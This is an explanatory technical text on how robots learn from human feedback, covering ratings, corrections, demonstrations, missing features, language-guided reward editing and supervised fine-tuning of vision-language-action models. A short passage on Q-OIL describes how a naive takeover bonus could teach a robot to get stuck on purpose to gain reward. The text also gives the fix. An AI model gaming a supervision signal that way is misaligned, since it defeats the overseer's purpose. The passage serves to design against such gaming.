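Q is the total reward the robot can expect after taking action a, and V is the average of Q over its possible actions, weighted by how often it takes them. Suppose staying put has a Q of 10 and moving has a Q of 4. If the robot does each half the time, V is 7, so the advantage of staying (Q − V) is 3. The advantage falls to 0.6 when the robot stays 90% of the time, and to zero when it always stays. By this account, praise for an action fades because the robot has learned to take it.

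COACH uses the rating f to adjust the robot's policy directly:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha f\, \nabla_\psi \ln \pi_\psi(a \mid s)$$

Here ψ stands for the policy's parameters, π for the probability of taking the action and α for the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

### When the teacher stops praising

Suppose a teacher has praised a robot warmly for staying near a ball and, now that it has learned to, gives only an occasional +1. With a step size of 0.5 and two possible actions, the two methods respond like this:

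| | TAMER: predicted rating for staying | COACH: probability of staying |
|---|---|---|
| After warm praise | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| After one mild +1 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| After another mild +1 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

If TAMER predicts a rating of 2.5 for moving forward, the robot now leaves the ball, even though the teacher has praised it only for staying. If the teacher says nothing, COACH changes nothing. TAMER also keeps its estimate if the designer treats silence as missing data, but the estimate falls even faster if the designer counts silence as zero.

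MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. After a single weak reward for staying put, the robot trained with TAMER drove forward. COACH learned all five behaviours they tested, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't involve combining skills. However, one of the researchers did all the training and knew how COACH interprets praise. A person who calls a mediocre action "fairly good" would make COACH repeat it more often, even if a better action were available.

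Neither TAMER nor COACH estimates the value weights. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted ratings and COACH as guiding the policy. A COACH robot that has learned to stay near a ball has no estimate of why the person wanted this, so it has little information for planning when the task changes.

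### Late signals

A rating always arrives after the behaviour it refers to. People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and the TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a "good" could refer to an action anywhere from 6 to 24 steps back. COACH assumed a delay of six steps and let each rating affect earlier actions too. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, applied each rating to everything the program had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. They weighted the prediction error for each action by the probability that the rating referred to it:

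$$\text{loss} = w\left(\hat H(s,a) - h\right)^2$$

Even with this rough guess at the delay, people could train a program in 15 minutes to play the Atari game Bowling, and it often scored higher than they did.

Delays can be much longer when a person supervises a robot and takes over if something goes wrong. The supervisor may be distracted or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor who stops a robot just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on its path. In the paper's method, supervisors say roughly how late they stepped in, and the robot's training uses this to compare stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor stepped in during one stretch and a stricter one let another pass, the first stretch must have been worse. In simulations,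 robots trained this way did better than those whose training ignored the delay.

### Real-time ratings from larger groups

Many early studies of real-time ratings had fewer than ten participants, sometimes including the designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people, who rated programs continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale. With ten minutes of ratings, the programs' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm alone.

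Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed these ratings in *Pref-GUIDE* and found that people often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and expect results later, which fits the experiment with the virtual dog. Their method turns the ratings into comparisons. It takes the ten ratings in each five-second window, compares all 45 pairs and counts differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. Models built from these comparisons then continue the training after the person has left.

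With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, these models worked better than models trained on the raw ratings in all three games. With all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game. Combining the 50 people's models by vote solved this, and in two games the vote beat a reward function designed by experts. Voting makes sense in a treasure hunt, where everyone wants the same result, but it would lose an individual owner's preferences, such as how high they want a robot to hold a mug.

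It also matters who decides when to give a rating. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. Some could open a thumbs-up or thumbs-down panel whenever they liked, while others saw it after every third delivery. The prompted group gave more ratings (9.2 per person, compared with 5.2), and more of them were positive (93%, compared with 78%). But the unprompted ratings reflected how safe people said they had felt much more accurately, possibly because the prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people were inclined to approve. The researchers also excluded four people who never gave feedback, and a robot that waits for unprompted ratings would learn nothing from such people.

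### Combining different signals

Because Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, a robot can combine pushes, comparisons and demonstrations. In a comparison, the set contains two trajectories. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have performed, and in a correction, every push they could have given. A "good" can count as choosing the robot's latest behaviour over what the person expected. If the signals are independent given θ, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

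$$P(\theta \mid c_1,\ldots,c_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid C_i,\theta)$$

Here cᵢ is the person's choice from the set Cᵢ. Each kind of signal can have its own β, since a person may compare trajectories more reliably than they push a robot's arm.

In the first worked example of an update, one push raised the robot's belief that its owner wanted the mug low from 0.5 to 0.77. Suppose the robot had instead asked the question to which the owner says "yes" with probability 0.9 if they want the mug low and 0.1 if they don't. A "yes" alone would have raised the belief to 0.90, and the push and the "yes" together would have raised it to 0.97. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations and preference questions in a single estimate.

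The robot knows the options in a comparison because it picks them itself, but with most other signals it has to guess what the person's options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when it guesses wrong. Suppose an owner demonstrates how to carry the mug and takes the high route because a chair that the robot hasn't noticed blocks the low one. If the owner wants the mug low, the low route has a reward of 2 and the high route 0. If the owner doesn't mind how high it is, the low route has a reward of 0 and the high route has 1 because it is shorter.

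With β = 1, a robot that thinks both routes were open gives the high route a probability of 0.12 if the owner wants the mug low and 0.73 if they don't mind. Its belief that the owner wants the mug low therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.14. A robot that knew about the chair would have learned nothing from the demonstration and stayed at 0.5. The error is worse if the robot assumes the person is more reliable. With β = 5, the belief falls below 0.0001.

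Some wrong guesses do little harm. If the robot imagines an option that nobody would have chosen, for instance, the probabilities barely change. The paper found that the damage varied widely and that the expected regret was zero in some conditions. It suggests that a robot could look for signals that make no sense given its assumed options, then check those options with the person. That wouldn't help with the chair, because an owner who doesn't mind the mug's height would often take the high route anyway, giving the robot no reason to suspect a mistake.

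## When the robot lacks the features that matter

In the chair example, the robot was wrong about what its owner could do. A robot can also be wrong about what its owner could want, because its designer left out a feature. Suppose the coffee arm scores paths on the mug's height and the path's length, with weights of −0.2 and −0.8, and has no feature for distance from a laptop. The owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. The push happens to lower the arm slightly and lengthen its path, so the two features change by (−0.1, 0.3). With α = 0.5, the coffee arm's usual update gives

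$$\theta = (-0.2, -0.8) + 0.5 \times (-0.1, 0.3) = (-0.25, -0.65)$$

The arm has learned that its owner minds long paths less than it had estimated. If five more pushes had the same effect, the weight on length would rise above zero, and the arm would start taking detours just to make its path longer, some of which might go over the laptop.

Keeping a full belief doesn't prevent this. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about its owner, and the push has a probability of 0.02 under one and 0.01 under the other. Both explain the push badly, but Bayes' rule only compares them, so the robot's belief in the slightly better one rises from 0.5 to 0.67. After ten such pushes it would reach 0.999.

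### Checking whether any weights explain the push

To catch this mistake, the robot has to ask whether any of its hypotheses is right, as well as which one is best. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by having the robot estimate the rationality coefficient β together with the value weights:

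$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta,\beta)\, b(\theta,\beta)$$

Here u is what the person did and b is the robot's belief. If the most probable β is low for every θ, the person's behaviour looks random whatever they are supposed to want. People rarely act at random, so a missing feature is a better explanation. (The researchers fix the length of θ at 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would predict exactly the same behaviour.)

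Suppose the owner can guide the arm along four paths: a low one, a short one, a compromise, and one around the laptop. An owner who wants the mug low values these at 2, 0, 1 and 0, and an owner who wants a short path values them at 0, 2, 1 and 0. The noisy-choice model gives these probabilities:

| Owner's choice, and what the robot supposes they want | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low path, wants the mug low | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
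| Low path, wants a short path | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Path around the laptop, wants either | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

If the robot starts with equal belief in every combination of wish and β, seeing the low path raises its belief that the owner wants the mug low to 0.84, and the most probable β is 3. Seeing the path around the laptop leaves its belief in each of the two wishes at 0.5 and raises its belief that β = 0 to 0.75, so the robot has learned nothing false and has a reason to stop and ask.

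Bobu and colleagues tested this on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a seven-joint robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, so when people kept the cup away from their own bodies, it spread probability evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

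The check failed when the person started from a different position. Some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others went straight over it, and the robot's confidence correctly stayed low. A missing feature is therefore hard to detect when it varies together with a feature the robot has.

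The opposite error also occurred, in which a single natural demonstration looked like noise even though the robot had the right feature. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. But the robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path by that measure dropped at once. The 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify the feature.

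### Doubting a push in real time

Estimating θ and β together is too slow during a movement. For corrections, the robot instead checks how efficiently the push changed the features it knows about:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

In this formula, u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, λ is the cost of effort, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for a seven-joint arm. Suppose λ = 1 and u* is a straight downward push of strength 1. Then β̂ is about 8 if the owner pushed with strength 1.2, but about 0.15 if the owner pushed sideways with strength 5 and lowered the arm by accident.

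The robot converts β̂ into a probability, w, that its features explain the push, and scales the usual update by it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, w\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

In the laptop example, a w of 0.1 would reduce the change in the weight on length from 0.15 to 0.015. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers told 12 more people what to correct, recorded their pushes, and calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature.

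Another 12 people corrected a learning arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the arm lacked the feature they were correcting. When people tried to straighten the cup, an arm with a fixed β could respond by changing the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its path became erratic. The arm that estimated β had significantly lower regret in these tasks and performed about as well as the fixed-β arm when no feature was missing. Participants also noticed less unintended learning in the arm that estimated β.

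But they didn't feel that this arm understood them better or completed the task better. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. The method also can't tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has a wrong model of how people choose. A more flexible reward model makes these problems even harder to detect, because some set of weights will fit almost any single correction. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with such a model would need many varied corrections to detect that no set of weights explains them all.

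### Adding the missing feature

Once a robot detects that it lacks a feature, somebody has to supply it. Ngui and colleagues build on an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person gives a few "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the arm over the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each trace. This takes far less data than full demonstrations of the task, but the person has to recognise which feature is missing and move the arm several times to demonstrate it.

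It is easier to say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, introduces a method called FLEX that uses a language model to turn such sentences into features. After each correction, FLEX goes through four steps:

1. Add. The language model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
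2. Generalise. The model states the intention behind the correction, here protecting devices from spills, and broadens any feature that the intention covers. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronics.
3. Mask. The model considers each feature in turn and removes those that the task doesn't need, such as distance to a bowl.
4. Set the weights. The robot fits θ to demonstrations, using the noisy-choice model, and replans.

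FLEX therefore uses language to identify which features matter and demonstrations to learn how much they matter. It ignores what a sentence like "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies about how much distance from the laptop matters.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in simulated grid worlds, using GPT-4o as the language model throughout. One alternative could only add features, another started with a long list and could only remove them, and the last asked the language model for a complete new list in a single request. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

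| Edits needed | Add only | Remove only | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One addition | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| One generalisation | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| One removal | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

### Five corrections in a row

Earlier edits continue to affect how a home robot behaves, so the researchers also tested sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm. In one sequence, the user first tells the arm to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking that the bowl matters. The user then asks it not to spill on a laptop. When the bowl appears beside the laptop, the learned preference for the bowl draws the arm towards the laptop, and the user says to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The arm avoids both and the user is satisfied, though a robot with only a laptop feature would avoid the phone only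 because it is near the laptop. In the final stage the laptop is gone, and such a robot would carry coffee over the phone.

FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its performance in earlier and later stages. The alternatives needed more corrections, and their performance fell as the corrections accumulated. They collected irrelevant features, failed to broaden old ones and fitted the most recent stage. The researchers designed the sequences to require all three kinds of edit, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often a real household would need them.

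Twelve people then worked through such sequences using FLEX and the add-only and remove-only methods. They typed corrections while watching a simulated arm, which updated after each correction. The researchers kept this part in simulation because some of the alternative methods made the arm move erratically. Afterwards, they combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm, and ran the learning offline. FLEX again recovered the intended reward by the end of the sequence. No one has yet used FLEX to correct a physical arm and seen its behavior update in response.

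Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Against the remove-only method, only the difference in understanding their intent was significant. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly in either comparison.

### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot can have the right feature and still know almost nothing about how much weight to give it. Suppose someone gives four demonstrations of carrying a mug past a laptop. The mug never tilts more than two degrees, but its distance from the laptop is 10, 45, 25 and 60 centimetres. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps they were concentrating on keeping the mug level.

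Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this by giving every feature its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\theta_i\Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

If βᵢ is zero, the person paid no attention to feature i, and the demonstrations are equally probable whatever θᵢ is, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they do in simulated demonstrations where someone is attending to them. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task, since these vary too. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

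When the robot learns from the demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high β in the new ones and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features. This keeps the robot from concluding that tilting the mug is fine if a person lets it tilt while concentrating on the laptop.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm in three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations per task, and the researchers measured how much these improved a reward function learned from a fixed starting set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour.

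The differences were significant but small, and they depended on the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming a feature may therefore help more because the robot knows what the person was concentrating on than because the person demonstrates it better.

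Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it, as many as preferred seeing the robot's behaviour. The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

### Features that matter only sometimes

Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off. With a fixed feature, the robot would have to learn a new weight every time someone turned a knob. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weight and adjust the feature instead:

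$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s), s\big)$$

The calibrated feature φᵢ′ is a function of the ordinary feature and the whole state s, including the stove's temperature. Its value should change sharply near the stove when the stove is hot, and be the same at every distance when it is off. The weight θᵢ still measures how much the person cares about avoiding heat compared with, say, protecting the laptop.

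To teach the robot a missing feature, the person compares pairs of states with only that feature in mind. For example, if asked which state is better with respect to distance from the laptop, they might choose one with an empty mug near the laptop over one with a full mug in the same place. They can also answer that two states are equal, which helps the robot learn where the feature stops mattering.

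In simulation, robots with calibrated features reached the same accuracy as other methods with as few as a tenth of the ordinary preference questions. With only five to ten such questions, they were up to 15% more accurate. All the methods had the same amount of training beforehand, but it took 100 comparisons for each context-dependent feature, so most of the teaching happens before the task.

Twelve people taught a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. After only 25 comparisons, they rated the calibrated features as matching their preferences better than the ordinary ones. Using 50 comparisons was significantly better than using 25, but adding another 50 made no significant difference. Unlike participants in this section's other studies, they taught the robot their own preferences, which varied. For distance from a person, six shared one general preference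 and the other six described five variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different.

### A push and a sentence together

FLEX uses words to choose features and leaves the weights to demonstrations. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, keep the features fixed and use words to help set the weights. When a person pushes the robot and speaks at the same time, one language model picks out the features that the sentence is about. Another estimates how far each weight should move, μᵢ, and how confident it is. The update for each feature is

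$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

ΔΦᵢ is the change the push made to the feature. The variance σᵢ² is small when the language model is confident. Λᵢ is small for features the sentence is about and large for the rest, so their weights barely change.

Suppose an owner pushes an arm away from a laptop and accidentally lifts it, so that distance from the laptop rises by 0.4 and height by 0.2. With some plausible settings, the weights change like this:

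| What the owner does | Weight on distance from the laptop | Weight on height |
|---|---|---|
| Only pushes | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Pushes and says "Keep away from the laptop" | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| Pushes and says "Careful!" | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The clear sentence removes the accidental lesson about height. The vague one adds almost nothing, so the robot relies on the push. (The settings are α = 0.5, σ² = 0.1 and μ = 0.5 for the clear instruction about the laptop, and σ² = 10 and μ = 0.1 for the vague one.)

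In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's error in the weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for learning from steering corrections alone. Another version used the sentence to set the weights and gave the language model the physical correction only as background. It did about as well as QuickLAP in simulation, but significantly worse with 15 non-expert drivers in a simulator. The simulated sentences had referred directly to features, whereas real people said things like "move to the right lane". QuickLAP handled even the sentences of a driver who said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle and another who said "coin" instead of "cone".

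The drivers found QuickLAP significantly more understandable and collaborative than learning from corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use. It ran live, but recording, transcribing and interpreting a sentence took roughly three to six seconds, by which time a moving arm may have passed the laptop.

### Plausible features the person didn't mean

A language model can greatly reduce how much a person has to teach a robot, because one sentence can replace several feature traces or dozens of comparisons. The model fills in what the person left unsaid with what most people would mean. Someone who says "Not over my laptop" may want the arm to avoid all electronics, or may only want to see the screen. FLEX would probably choose electronics in both cases, so the arm would keep the coffee away from the phone charger even if the person wanted it there.

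In separate tests of FLEX's operations, each with a known right answer, the language model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of removals. If such errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model can't recover a personal preference that the sentence doesn't contain. The FLEX researchers acknowledge that their method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and their study assigned everyone sensible ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Guessing the most common preference would have been wrong, at least in detail, for about half the people Forsey-Smerek and colleagues studied.

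QuickLAP has a related weakness because it assumes the language model's confidence is justified. In the example above, only 0.03 of the 0.45 came from the push. If the model had confidently misinterpreted the sentence and set μ to −0.5, the weight would have fallen by 0.38, even though the owner had pushed the arm in the right direction.

An invented feature may also be harder to detect than a missing one. When no feature explains a correction, β is low, but a plausible wrong feature explains the correction well. For example, distance from the laptop explained the movements of people who were protecting their clothes. A robot that learns such a feature may behave correctly until someone rearranges the objects on the table.

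As a safeguard, the robot could name the new feature and let the person reject it. Merker and colleagues similarly suggest that the robot ask whether neglected features matter before it requests demonstrations. But a name may not be enough. When their robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it how to work safely close to the laptop, and others moved the arm as far away as they could. The researchers propose showing people the intended behaviour alongside the name, which would also let an owner object before the robot acts on it.

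## Online learning with large neural networks

The coffee arm learns at most three weights, and the scouts learn four. The neural networks that control newer robots can have billions of parameters, and a person building a house could have any of an enormous number of designs in mind. One push or one "no" gives too little information to set that many parameters or identify the design, so large systems do most of their learning before they interact with the user.

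The user's feedback can still change an explicit estimate of what the user wants, as it does in the coffee arm. That estimate can guide behaviour in situations the user never commented on. Feedback can instead change the policy, the network that turns observations into actions, without producing such an estimate. This change persists, but there is no separate record of the reason for it. Feedback can also leave every parameter unchanged and alter only the context, the instructions and past messages that the model receives. A change to the context works immediately and stops working when someone removes it.

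### Inferring a house from a few blocks

*AssistanceZero* keeps an explicit estimate of θ. It treats building a house in a simplified version of the block game Minecraft as an assistance game, in which only the person knows the shared reward. Here θ is the plan of the house, which gives the correct block type, or air, for every position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

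The assistant can't store a probability for every plan, so a neural network estimates the probability of each of ten block types at each position, about 11,000 numbers in all. Suppose it gives an empty position a 70% chance of needing stone and a 30% chance of staying empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probabilities were 40% and 60%, placing stone would be worth −0.2 points, and the assistant would do better to wait.

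To plan further ahead, the method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of each move and the reward for it. In an assistance game both depend on θ, because the person's next action depends on the plan. The network therefore has four outputs, all based on the history h of the game so far:

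- π(a_R | h), the assistant's promising actions
- V(h), the reward still to come
- p(θ | h), the probable plan
- p(a_H | h), the person's probable next action

Before moving, the assistant simulates many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation it tries the action that maximises

$$Q(h,a_R) + c\,\pi(a_R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a_R)}$$

Q is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, and N counts how often the search has tried it. The second term, scaled by c, favours actions that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried. The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction and averages the reward over the probable plans:

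$$\hat R(h,a_H,a_R) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h')\,R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$$

Here h′ is the history with the two new actions added. When a simulation reaches a new situation, V estimates the remaining value, and the result updates Q.

All four outputs improve during training, when the simulator has access to the true plan. With a real person, the estimated plan changes as the history grows, so the assistant can adapt at its next move without retraining.

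### Training with a simulated builder

The training needs far more practice than real people could provide, so the researchers had to simulate a builder. Networks trained purely to earn reward were unrealistically good, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. A network that imitated 18 recorded sessions from five people finished only 17%. Combining imitation with search brought this to 44%, and the researchers used that version to train the final assistant. They then tested it on new houses:

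| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what builders do | 240 | 2% |
| Same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

In a separate comparison, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't search, built at most 7% even after extensive tuning. Most blocks that PPO placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Search seems to matter mainly during training, since switching it off afterwards made no difference to the assistant's performance.

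Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break similar ones.

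This is good evidence that an explicit estimate can work with an enormous number of possible goals. The assistant learns one person's plan, although its starting expectations come from houses that other people built. But a building plan is easier to infer than a trade-off between speed and care, because each block the person places directly reveals part of the plan, and participants could see the exact plan on their screens.

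### Taking over and not taking over

For most physical tasks, nobody can neatly list the possible goals. Many robots therefore learn a policy from a supervisor who takes over when something goes wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, describe a driver who watches a self-driving rally car, takes the controls when it skids towards the edge of the track, and hands them back once the car is safe.

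The Expert Intervention Learning algorithm also learns from the time when the driver does not take over. It assumes the car's actions then were good enough, so their estimated value should lie above a threshold. A takeover means the situation had become bad, so its value should lie below the threshold, and the driver's steering shows how to recover. With both kinds of evidence, a car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute of driving.

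What a robot can learn from a supervisor's inaction depends on why people step in. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not people took over. They tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over a longer stretch. Inaction may therefore mean only that the robot still seems to be making progress. The corrections were also imperfect, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

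Q-OIL therefore gives the robot a bonus for the person's actions and only weakly pushes it to copy them. A simple bonus could backfire. If the bonus is 0.5 and the robot discounts the next step's value by a factor of 0.9, an action that gets it stuck and prompts a takeover could gain 0.45 in estimated value. The robot would learn to get stuck. To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two value estimates towards different targets:

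$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and b is the bonus, which is zero unless the person is in control. The robot chooses actions using Q_bonus, but future value always comes from Q_task, which contains no bonus, so the robot gains nothing by getting stuck.

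On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning without the bonus never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the other method in 30%, though each made only ten attempts.

### How quickly real robots improve

The two-armed robot started with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. VLAs can attempt many tasks but often fail at the parts that need precision. Several recent systems let them practise while a person supervises.

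*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) updates the whole VLA. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) freezes the VLA and trains a small network to refine its movements. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the VLA, but uses the person's corrections to limit how far the refinements may stray.

| System | Practice on the robot | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
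| EXPO-FT, eight tasks | 19 minutes on average | 68% | 100% |
| RL Token, inserting a screw | 15 minutes to 5 hours across its tasks | 20% | 65% |
| BEE, three real tasks and one simulated | 25 to 70 attempts per task, plus about 20 recorded earlier | 39% | 91% |

EXPO-FT's tasks included flipping a plastic egg and plugging in a string of lights, and it succeeded in all 30 test attempts at each. A policy that failed one time in ten would still succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so the result for any single task is somewhat uncertain. Training the VLA only to copy the person's corrections raised the average success rate to just 74%, so much of the improvement came from practising with a signal for success.

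These practice times leave out a lot of work. Where necessary, Dong and colleagues first collected demonstrations until the VLA succeeded about 40% of the time, and people had to reset some tasks between attempts. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, five minutes of data on the hardest part of a task took about 40 minutes to gather. The networks can update during practice, but a user would usually wait minutes or hours for a dependable change.

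BEE deals with a problem that also affected the coffee arm, where people changed the cup's tilt while trying to change its height. Zhao and colleagues train a model to predict the person's correction in each dimension i of the movement, âᵢ, and how much such corrections vary, σᵢ. They then limit

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where aᵢ is the robot's chosen movement and D is the number of dimensions. On the phone-charging task, corrections to the most variable joint varied about three times as much as those to the most consistent one. The same departure from the predicted correction therefore counts only about a ninth as much for the variable joint. With equal amounts of data, BEE's average success was 91%, compared with 58% for RL Token. RL Token did reach 97% on the phone-charging task with about three times as much data.

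Supervisors may not have to handle every takeover themselves. *UniIntervene++* (2026) hands routine takeovers to an automated assistant and reached 90% success on five real tasks after 29 to 131 minutes of training. However, the robot learns nothing about what the user wants from these automated takeovers.

### Skills or values?

All these systems reward finishing the task. A robot trained this way can learn to put a flower in a bottle without learning whether its owner would like it done slowly. The takeovers reflect one supervisor's habits, but the aim is a policy that works for anybody. The same applies to *π∗0.6* (2025), which trains a whole VLA on demonstrations, practice and corrections. According to Xu and colleagues, it alternates between collecting data and training offline, and more than doubled the rate at which robots completed long tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry.

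*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to learning values. People compare two complete attempts at a task by standards they choose themselves, such as speed or carefulness, and give a separate answer for each standard. A network learns from these answers to score any attempt by any standard, using the same noisy-choice model as for ordinary comparisons.

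The policy then trains on past attempts labelled with their scores, so a user can later ask for high speed or great care. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this approach did 38 percentage points better than methods that learned from success labels or from a single overall preference.

New comparisons affect the policy only after another round of training, but a user can change the requested scores at any time without retraining. Each user decides how much care to ask for, but the meaning of "careful" comes from everyone's comparisons of attempts, so someone with an unusual idea of carefulness would still get the common one.

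### What one sentence can fix

Retraining a robot for each new kitchen is slow, and the person watching can often say at once what went wrong. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested how far that helps when the VLA stays frozen. They first sorted the failures of two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks:

| Failure | Example | Share of failing instructions |
|---|---|---|
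| Misunderstanding the task | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47–50% |
| Choosing the wrong object | Takes a can when asked for milk | 22–25% |
| Misjudging a movement | Reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres off | 22–23% |
| Losing the plan | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5–7% |

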